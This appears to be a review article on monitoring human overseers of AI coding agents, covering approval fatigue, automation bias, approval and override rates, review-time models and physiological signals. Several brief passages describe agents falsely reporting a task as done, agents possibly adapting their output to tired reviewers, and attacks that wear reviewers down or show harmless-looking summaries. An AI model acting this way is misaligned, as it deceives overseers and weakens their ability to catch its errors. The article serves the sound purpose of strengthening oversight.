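# Behavioural monitoring of overseers and AI agents to keep human oversight effective

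## Human oversight of AI agents and how it weakens

Behavioural monitoring of human oversight means measuring what people do while they supervise AI systems, and what the systems do under that supervision, to judge whether the supervision still works. The systems are mostly AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by taking actions such as running commands or editing files, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and leaves the user to act on it. Much of the evidence comes from agents that write software, such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

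Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to move customers' addresses from an old database table to a new one. The agent reads the existing code, writes a script that copies the addresses, runs some tests and then asks for permission to delete the old table. But the script has failed to copy a few hundred foreign addresses. If the developer approves the deletion, the shop may lose those addresses.

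The developer here is the agent's overseer, the person who reviews, approves, interrupts or corrects its work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the job as monitoring the system and intervening when a risk calls for it, and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Day to day, the overseer answers permission prompts, each asking for approval of one action before the agent takes it. Some products also let the overseer change the action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand control back so that the person can edit an action's details before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The overseer may also watch the agent's steps as they happen, stop it midway, or audit the result afterwards, in this case by counting the rows in both tables. *Human oversight of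 agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, found that the work often starts earlier, with setting limits on the agent and drafting a plan with it.

Using an AI tool and overseeing its use can be separate jobs. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a radiologist uses an AI tool to read a scan and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. With agents, the two roles have largely merged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) links this to product design, because providers tell users to check the output and agents ask those same users to approve their actions. The developer who wants the addresses moved by this afternoon is therefore also the only person checking how the agent moves them.

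### Four conditions for effective oversight

Human oversight of an AI agent is effective when the person can and does notice and correct the agent's errors. Putting a person in front of the prompt is not enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and conclude that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

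*Causal power* is the ability to change the outcome. The developer has it if clicking "reject" stops the deletion, or if a backup makes the deletion reversible. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. Coding agents can produce a less obvious version of the same failure. If the developer switched on automatic approval an hour ago, or approved a script with the deletion buried in it, no prompt about the old table appears.

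*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The developer must realise that the command deletes the table, that the copy is incomplete, and that rejecting the command would prevent the loss. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary, but permission prompts often provide far too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage that agents had done to files and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to the damage in 31 of them. The prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

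Sterz and colleagues use *self-control* to mean that a person can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep takes this ability away, and tedium can too. Their example of tedium is a person who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention will wander. Similarly, a developer who knows exactly what deleting a table does may still approve the deletion when it is the two-hundredth prompt of the day.

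*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and weighs it sensibly against the other things at stake. Having the same person use and oversee the agent does the most harm here. If a manager judges the developer by the number of finished features, checking the old table carefully takes time and brings no reward. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a recruiter who must both pick the best candidates and correct an AI system's unfair rankings.

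On this account, oversight can be more or less effective. What is good enough for a throwaway prototype would not be enough for a customer database, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in any given setting. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so someone who must approve actions without understanding them, or without being able to stop them, is not morally responsible for the result. The employer then has someone to blame but gains no protection. Gaube and colleagues call this the illusion of human control.

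### How the conditions erode

Most of what researchers know about failing oversight predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and aircraft flight decks where automatic control had left operators with little to do except watch and take over in an emergency. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log was a classic countermeasure, but it failed because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, people can click to approve an AI agent's action without checking it.

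The half-hour figure from the older experiments does not apply directly to coding agents. An operator watching a quiet dial has almost nothing to look at, while a coding agent produces text, code and prompts faster than anyone can read them, with only the occasional error to catch. Attention probably fades in both cases, but it would be a mistake to plan shifts around thirty minutes based on those experiments.

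Loss of vigilance is only part of why oversight weakens. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related effects. Complacency sets in when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as when the developer writes a different feature while the agent works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. People miss problems that the system did not flag, and they act on its bad advice, as when the agent wrongly reports that it has copied all the addresses and the developer believes it. The result is overreliance, which means accepting output when it is wrong.

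Both effects appear in experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training, citing research suggesting that people who have already seen a system's errors get better at spotting them. Both findings can be true, because training may teach people what an error looks like without giving them a lasting habit of looking for one. A reliable system makes that habit harder to keep, since it is rational to turn to other work when the automation is nearly always right. This suggests that overseers will pay less attention as agents improve.

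Permission prompts also cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about two safeguards for the same coding agent, one requiring five decisions from its reviewer and the other three hundred. The second nominally involves more oversight, but a harmful action deep in the long run of routine requests is more likely to get through because the reviewer is by then approving out of habit. Practitioners' accounts of their own behaviour are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approve by default, and just under half believed they read requests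 carefully. One interviewee called reading them carefully exhausting.

Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 33.6% is too low, because people were reporting their own carelessness. They also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In an experiment by Yan, which they cite as well, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's remit.

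Some users turn the prompts off. In the study of damaged files, 80 of the 290 reports involved people who had set the agent to proceed without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. These users gave up their own causal power at the moment of action. Attackers can also exploit fatigue. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary. It also reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking for approval of each action.

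Human oversight weakens most slowly through loss of skill. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be effectively inexperienced when the automation fails. In the shorter term, an operator who is called in suddenly lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get one.

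Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators, because the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand and relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. Software development may be in a similar position now. Thirteen of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had at least seven years of programming experience, so most of them had learned to write code before agents could do it for them. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

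### What developers do when they cannot read everything

Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents several times a week or more. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked at reasoning or logs only glanced at them. They checked the work mainly at the end, which was difficult because they had not written the code and did not know it well. One spent quite a while understanding the code just to change a font size. The developers also felt they had to reread the whole result each time an agent fixed something, in case the fix had altered other parts.

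So the developers took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though in the shop's case that would depend on whether any test included a foreign address. They skimmed summaries and trusted themselves to spot anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they deferred to the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month before, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

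Dhanorkar and colleagues think some such shortcuts are inevitable rather than lazy, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Not everyone took them every time, and one developer reads and approves each line when the code belongs to a larger system. The study is limited because 12 of its 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and because participants delegated small tasks, for which a glance during the run and a check at the end may have been enough. The finding that people rarely watch agents at work is therefore the least safe one to extend to long tasks. In Salerno and colleagues' survey a year later, 67.0% said they check reasoning traces or logs, though the question did not separate checking during the run from checking afterwards.

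A figure like 67.0% is hard to interpret because people's accounts of their own reviewing are poor evidence of how they review. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found a gap between what code reviewers said they would do and what they did. Outcomes are not much better evidence, because as long as the agent makes no serious mistake, an overseer who reads everything and one who reads nothing produce the same approvals and the same working software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general condition oversight saturation and notes that it can be present long before any particular failure gets through. Oversight is worth measuring directly because self-reports and outcomes can both miss this condition.

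### An inventory of monitoring methods

Mitchell and colleagues give the fullest description so far of behavioural monitoring as applied to agents. Their position paper, which has no experiments of its own, collects remedies for weak oversight from research on automation and human-computer interaction. It sorts them into six families, including deliberate friction, training and scheduled breaks. Behavioural monitoring is the family that treats the quality of oversight as measurable in the interaction between person and machine.

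The signals that are easiest to collect come from the review record, which logs what the overseer was shown, opened, approved or rejected, and how long each step took. Time signals show whether reviews get shorter while approvals hold steady, or fail to get longer as the agent's work grows more complex. Override signals show whether the overseer disagrees with the agent less and less. Evidence-seeking signals show whether the overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues reason that a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. The record can show, for example, whether a developer opened the migration script before approving a deletion.

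Other methods test both the overseer and the agent. A planted error, which Mitchell and colleagues call a canary, is a known fault put before an overseer to see whether they catch it. A miss is direct evidence of weakened judgement, and an employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. The equivalent for an agent is an impossible task, such as summarising a file that no longer exists, which shows whether the agent reports that it failed. Bainbridge had doubts about a related idea in 1983, warning that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially increased its failure rate.

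In audits, reviewers re-examine old decisions or compare the agent's summary of its work with the action log, the raw record of its steps, tool calls and results. Finally, Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether the style of the agent's output changes as the overseer tires, for instance by becoming more confident or easier to skim. They want to know whether the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it, which is a particular risk if developers train agents on approvals given by tired people.

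Mitchell and colleagues describe two of these methods, the evidence-seeking signals and the comparison of agent style with overseer fatigue, as their own new proposals. So far, only argument supports these two. The rest have precedents in other fields, such as airport baggage screening, where screeners are shown artificial threat images, and studies of clinicians who face repeated computer alerts.

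Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that these methods are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. They add that the methods are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it. They say that how best to use monitoring given these problems is a matter for further work.

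### From signal to response

Mitchell and colleagues class many of the monitoring methods as indirect because detecting a problem does not fix it. Each such method has to go from a signal to an inference about oversight, and then to a response. For example, the signal might be a review record showing that a developer's time per prompt dropped from twenty seconds to three over an afternoon, with hardly any rejections. The inference might be that the developer has stopped reading the prompts, though easier prompts would produce the same numbers. The response might be a break, or a second reviewer for anything that deletes data.

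The four conditions help in choosing a response once a problem has been inferred, because each calls for a different remedy when it is not met. A tired developer needs rest, but rest would not help one who does not understand the database. If the problem is a bonus for speed, the manager is the one who can fix it. Mitchell and colleagues sort their methods by goals such as preventing fatigue, but Sterz and colleagues describe what helps and hinders each condition, so the methods can be matched to the conditions.

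| Signal | Conditions it could inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each review | Self-control, epistemic access | Practice and easy prompts also make people faster |
| Rate of overrides | Self-control, fitting intentions | The agent may have improved |
| Requests for more evidence | Epistemic access, fitting intentions | An expert may not need to ask |
| Planted errors | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | A miss does not show which of them failed |
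| Audits of past decisions and action logs | All four | The answer comes after the action |
| Agent style compared with overseer fatigue | Epistemic access, self-control | Whether the style caused the lapse or only accompanied it |

Causal power appears only in the row for audits, because watching the developer's behaviour cannot show an employer whether the reject button works. The employer has to compare rejections with the action log to see whether the agent stopped. Interventions do sometimes fail. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that correcting an agent in the middle of a task did not bring it back on track, and had to stop it and start again.

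## Signals in the record of approvals and reviews

The software that shows permission prompts can also store the answers and their timing, so an employer can build a review record without a camera or a sensor. Few teams seem to record even what the agents do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they log or audit the agents' actions.

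An employer can compute five measures from a review record. For each measure, one pattern would suggest a lapse, but at least one innocent cause produces the same pattern. In the table, a diff shows the lines that a change adds or removes, and a turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

| Measure | What the software logs | How to compute it | Possible lapse | Innocent cause |
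|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Each prompt and its answer | Approvals divided by prompts answered | Climbs towards 100% | The agent asks only for sensible things |
| Review time | When the prompt appeared and when the answer came | Seconds per prompt, set against the size of the request | Falls, or stays flat as requests grow | Practice, or reading the code in another window |
| Overrides and interruptions | Rejections and stops in mid-task | Rejections per prompt, interruptions per turn | Falls towards zero | A better agent or clearer instructions |
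| Requests for more information | Files and diffs opened, questions asked | Share of prompts with at least one, for risky and routine requests separately | Risky requests get no more than routine ones | The overseer already knows the code |
| Edits after acceptance | Changes to accepted output | Share of accepted items that the overseer then alters or deletes | Whole blocks go in untouched | The output was right |

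### Approval rates

Anthropic has published two approval rates for its tool Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives the 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later, in August 2026, gives 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it drew its sample, so the four-point difference may come from different users or prompts.

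Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, while people have little reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also had a reason to present manual approval as weak, because it published the approval rate for individual requests in a post announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts.

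A high approval rate is, on its own, weak evidence that a reviewer isn't checking. Suppose that each of an agent's requests independently has a 1% chance of being bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests on average, which is more than Claude Code users do. Out of 200 requests, this reviewer would reject two on average, but the chance that none of the 200 is bad is 0.99^200, or about 13%. In that case, the perfect reviewer would have the same record as someone who approved everything without looking.

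Two hundred straight approvals are some evidence that a reviewer isn't checking requests. Someone who never looks will always produce that record, so if 1% of requests are bad, it is about 7.5 times as likely from them as from a perfect reviewer. But if only 0.1% are bad, a perfect reviewer has an 82% chance of approving all 200, and the ratio drops to 1.2, which is close to useless. The approval rate therefore becomes less informative as agents improve and make fewer bad requests. An employer usually doesn't know how many requests were bad, which is one reason to plant a known number of errors.

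The approval rate also leaves out commands that users have approved in advance. Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which approve a whole class of commands. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had made such a rule for Bash, the program that runs typed commands. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or run other commands. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Depending on the answer, between a quarter and a half of active users had effectively stopped reviewing commands one by one. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

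Users can also skip approval prompts in ways other than allow-rules. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched to the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The approval rate excludes all commands that ran this way, so it should be reported with the share of the agent's actions that were sent to a person for approval.

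Splitting the rate by type of action also helps. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. These are self-reports, with the weaknesses already described, but they give an employer good reason not to assume that developers who review code carefully also check actions carefully before approving them.

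### Overrides and interruptions

An overseer can overrule an agent by rejecting a request or by letting it run and stopping it midway. Experienced users seem to prefer the second approach. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users, so the increase in automatic approval may not be a sign of neglect.

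Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the data, and it would mean that the falling use of approval prompts isn't a sign of weaker oversight. But there are other possible reasons for the pattern. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings push beginners towards approving each step. Turns without prompts may also last longer, which would leave more time to interrupt each one. And because the two trends are averages over many users, they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the same people who interrupt.

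The reasons for interrupting matter as well. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help to carry on alone. Wu and colleagues' respondents reported similar reasons, with 65% intervening when the agent has misunderstood the task but only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption is therefore good evidence that someone was watching, but much weaker evidence that they would have noticed a dangerous command. With automatic approval switched on, a deletion may also finish before anyone can stop it.

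A fall in interventions can mean that an agent needs less correction or that its overseers have stopped checking its work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely, although Claude itself judged whether tasks succeeded.

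Hospitals and clinics have counted overrides for much longer. The roles are reversed there, because the software raises a warning and the person dismisses it, so a high override rate is the worrying sign. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, about matters such as vaccines and screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

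Ancker and colleagues studied whether clinicians were overloaded by alerts or had become used to them. For each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting any reminder dropped by 30%. It dropped by another 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Acceptance did not fade in the months after a new reminder was introduced, except for one about flu vaccination, where the season is a more likely explanation. These results suggest that uninformative alerts were overloading clinicians.

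The study compares clinicians who received more reminders with clinicians who received fewer, so it can't show how one person's attention changes over a day. Still, it suggests that anyone tracking overrides of an agent should also record how many prompts each task generates and how many are repeats. Otherwise a change in the agent's settings could be mistaken for a change in the overseer.

Ancker and colleagues did not check which overrides were correct, and many would have been. Even a very quick dismissal can be sensible. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and being prompted to update something else that was not a priority at that moment.

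### Review time

Timing data is most convincing when the time is too short for any review. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims where the diagnosis wasn't one that Cigna accepted for the test, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

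The numbers came from Cigna's own documents, including monthly scorecards of how many cases each doctor had cleared. According to one scorecard, a single doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two months of full-time work is roughly 340 hours, so even with no other duties this doctor would have had about ten seconds per claim, an upper limit that can be calculated from the number of decisions without timing each review.

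Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. According to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company said the system covers about 50 common, low-cost services and pays correctly coded claims automatically. It said the remaining claims go to a doctor for individual review, at most 50 at a time. Policyholders sued, and in 2025 a federal court let part of their case proceed. A ruling at that stage doesn't settle whether the allegations are true, as Courthouse News explained. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

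If the 1.2 seconds is right, nobody was reading patient files, because nobody can open and read one that fast. Whether anyone needed to is arguable. The former executive who helped to create the system told ProPublica that it identified claims which Cigna had a right to deny. On that view, someone made the judgement earlier, when drawing up the list, much as a developer makes one decision when writing an allow-rule and none afterwards. The time per case can show that no real review took place at the later step, but not whether the list was any good.

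Most reviews of an agent's work fall in a range where no fixed number of seconds means much. Three seconds is plenty for a request to list some files and hopeless for a 400-line script. It makes more sense to compare people with their own past, and to allow for the size of what they are reviewing. A simple model does both:

log(time) = personal baseline + slope × log(complexity)

This model is an illustration and has not been validated. Time is the number of seconds between the prompt and the answer, and complexity could be the number of lines in the request. The logarithms keep a few very long reviews from dominating the fit, and they make the slope describe proportional changes. With a slope of 0.5, a request four times as long takes twice as long to review. The software would fit the two numbers for each person over, say, their last few hundred prompts, then watch for changes.

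| | One-line command | 100-line script |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern (slope 0.5) | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Lower baseline, same slope | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Same baseline, slope near zero (0.05) | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |

A falling baseline means the person has sped up on everything by the same factor. The cause could be skimming, practice, or a move to a project they know well. A slope near zero is more worrying because it means the person spends about as long on a short command as on a long script. Practice makes people read faster, but a long script should still take them longer.

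A developer who approves a 100-line script in five seconds may have already read it in an editor, or the script may be boilerplate that nobody needs to read. Long review times can also mislead, since the developer may have spent a ten-minute review on a coffee break. The slope of review time against request length is impossible to estimate on a day when every request is one line long.

Wu and colleagues used a related method to filter careless answers out of their own survey. They had 379 responses from a recruitment channel that attracted such answers, and the completion times had two peaks. They fitted two log-normal distributions (bell curves when the times are plotted on a log scale) and found that a response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group. They then dropped every response under 13 minutes. Everyone in that group had filled in the same questionnaire,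 but permission prompts vary far more, so the model above needs a term for complexity.

### Acceptances and edits, tested on students

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether several of these measures track real lapses in a study of 55 programming students. The students had an hour to solve a standard Java exercise with Clover, a code-completion tool that suggests one line at a time, which the user accepts by pressing Tab. Occasionally Clover suggested a line that didn't fit, such as one that counted down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted such a line failed an attention check, but nobody had told them there would be any checks.

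The share of suggestions that a student accepted with Tab correlated at 0.73 with the share of checks they failed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dwell time, the time between a suggestion appearing and the student's first action, correlated at only −0.26. Students who looked for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but the squared correlations show that dwell time accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the students' ranking on failed checks, compared with 53% for Tab acceptance. With 55 students, a correlation of −0.26 is also close to what chance alone could produce.

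The 0.73 is also inflated because it partly reflects how much the students used the tool. A failed check is itself an accepted suggestion, so the same keypress raises both numbers. Ten of the 55 students never accepted a line with Tab and left it unchanged, so they could fail a check only by typing the bad line by hand. Comparing how often each student accepted good lines and bad ones would be more informative. A student who accepts 90% of the good lines and 10% of the bad ones is reading them, but if bad lines are rare, that student's overall acceptance rate will look much like that of someone who accepts 90% of both without reading.

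Dwell time was a weak signal partly because students could check a line in other ways. Those who spent less time looking at suggestions ran their code more often (−0.47), and Hutchison and colleagues think that some accepted quickly and then tested the result. A short look can also mean that a good programmer spotted a bad line immediately. Longer dwell times even went with slightly fewer tests passed on the finished program (−0.17), although the paper's discussion section states the opposite. This relationship is too weak to support much of a conclusion.

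Clover's logs also show that a bare count of acceptances would be misleading. On average, each student accepted 17.1 lines with Tab and left them unchanged, accepted another 17.7 and changed them immediately, and accepted 0.6 and then deleted them. Hutchison and colleagues count the changed and deleted lines, about half of all those accepted, as rejections. A log that recorded only the keypress would have counted them as approvals and made the students look about twice as compliant as they were.

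An edit shows that the student paid some attention to the line, which a keypress does not, but it doesn't show that they understood it, since people also rename variables in code they haven't thought about. The finished program would not have identified the inattentive students either, because failing checks correlated at only −0.17 with tests passed. These results come from one exercise in one course, with single-line suggestions. A coding agent produces hundreds of lines at once, so both the signals and their accuracy could be quite different.

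### Requests for more information

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence-seeking signal depends on whether an overseer checks risky requests more than routine ones. They would hope to see a developer open the script before a deletion but not before a routine test run. A developer who opens nothing in either case may have stopped reviewing, or may not need to look because they wrote the database.

Some of Wu and colleagues' results support the idea, at least for one kind of evidence. Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to say that they approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. But developers who consult documentation were more likely to approve the reading of secret files without close review. Counting how often people look something up would combine these two behaviours.

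In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied in more detail what careful and careless users do. They had 77 participants use a chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise an article about sneezing, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged. For the summary and the trip, they measured a participant's overreliance as the share of those errors that ended up in the final answer. For the ranking, they measured how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

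Meanwhile a browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar ones. This gave 154 clusters of behaviour, of which 54 passed their tests for consistency and 18 had clearly high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

- On the trip-planning task, overreliant users copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Careful users did so one to three times and often edited the result.
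- Careful users tended to read the task page before doing anything else. This never appeared in a cluster with high overreliance.
- On the survival ranking, overreliant users went back to the chatbot for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Careful users read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- When summarising, overreliant users scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and pasted a long block, while careful users made small changes to particular words.
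- Nine participants paused, typed and retyped follow-up questions to the chatbot, and then accepted its wrong answer anyway.

These patterns are suggestive, but they are not yet enough to build a monitor on. Liu and colleagues report no correlation coefficients and no figure for how accurately the patterns would identify an overreliant person, and they say they have too little data for a predictive model. The windows also start one second apart, so neighbouring ones are nearly identical, and a large number of them provides much less independent evidence than it seems to. The patterns also have innocent explanations. The 15-minute limit on each task would make anyone paste faster, and some participants may not have known that chatbots make things up.

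The nine hesitant participants are the most instructive about evidence-seeking. They had noticed that something was off. One question in the logs was "But there is no air on the moon?", and one participant reported arguing with the chatbot until it convinced them. A monitor that counted questions would have scored these people as careful, even though they put all their questions to the chatbot, which was the source of the error. A review record should therefore separate questions put to the agent from checks that don't rely on its answers. If the shop's developer asks the agent whether it copied every address, the record should list that as a question, whereas counting the rows in both tables would be an independent check.

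## Gaze, bodily signals and self-reports

A review record can show that a developer had a script open for forty seconds, but not whether they were reading it. Measuring the person directly might show this. An eye tracker records where someone looked, a watch records heartbeat and breathing, and people can report in a questionnaire how hard and how carefully they worked. These measures are all fairly easy to collect, but some are only weakly related to whether the person catches an error.

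### How the signals become numbers

An eye tracker films a person's eyes and estimates where the person is looking. To calibrate it, the person first looks at a few known points. Software then divides the recording into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot for a fraction of a second, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Common measures are the number of fixations and saccades per minute and the average size of the saccades in degrees. On a screen 57 centimetres away, one degree is about a centimetre. An employer may not need special equipment, because phone cameras and built-in webcams can now track gaze accurately, as *GazeCopilot* (2025) points out. The paper recommends processing the data on the developer's own machine and asking for explicit consent.

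Heart measures come from the gaps between beats. Heart rate is the number of beats per minute, and heart rate variability is how much the gaps differ from one another. Suppose a watch records four gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. Their standard deviation, or SDNN, is about 29 milliseconds. Another measure, RMSSD, uses the differences between neighbouring gaps, which here are 50, 60 and 50:

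RMSSD = √((50² + 60² + 50²) / 3) ≈ 54 milliseconds

Mental effort tends to raise heart rate and lower its variability. Physical effort, such as climbing stairs, does the same, so the survey *Human Mental Workload* calls it critical to keep physical load roughly constant during measurement. Other sensors record breathing, the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweat) and brain waves, through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

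These signals respond to mental work in the laboratory. In *Multisubject "Learning" for Mental Workload Classification*, people compared each item in a sequence with one they had seen two or three steps earlier. Their heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing all differed from those recorded during an easy version of the task. Outside such tasks, the signals are harder to interpret. *Combined Effects of Moderate Hypoxia and Sleep Restriction on Mental Workload* found that SDNN, a measure of heart rate variability, responded to a harder task, but also to low oxygen and lack of sleep. Some analyses of heart rate variability also need at least five minutes of clean recording, much longer than the four seconds a developer may take to answer a permission prompt.

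Researchers haven't settled on a best measure of mental workload. Tao, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload*, reviewed 91 studies that used 78 different measures and found no consensus on their validity. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* cites one review that favoured heart rate variability and another that favoured plain heart rate. Even a perfect measure of workload would not show whether a reviewer was working hard on the wrong part of the code.

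Questionnaires are much cheaper than measuring gaze or bodily signals. The most common one for workload, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers often average the six ratings. Studies of oversight add questions about confidence or thoroughness. The main weakness of questionnaires is that people can only report lapses they noticed.

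Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded most of these signals in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, while students in Bari and Copenhagen programmed with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, an EEG ratio that usually rises with mental effort was lower during the first task, and students blinked more during the second. Both changes are consistent with lower engagement, but each appeared in only one of the two tasks. Skin and heart measures did not distinguish working with the assistant from working without it.

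They also found that skin conductance correlated with how well students did when programming alone, but not when they had AI help. A monitor calibrated while someone programs alone could therefore fail when that person supervises an agent.

### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any signal can identify a person who is about to miss an error, a question that Burelli and colleagues' comparison of working with and without AI does not answer. The study began with interviews with 12 regular AI users, who associated their own inattention with short prompts, skimmed summaries, slouching and, in one case, scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked. Some knew they were being careless, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only when something visibly went wrong, such as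 an AI citing an article that did not exist.

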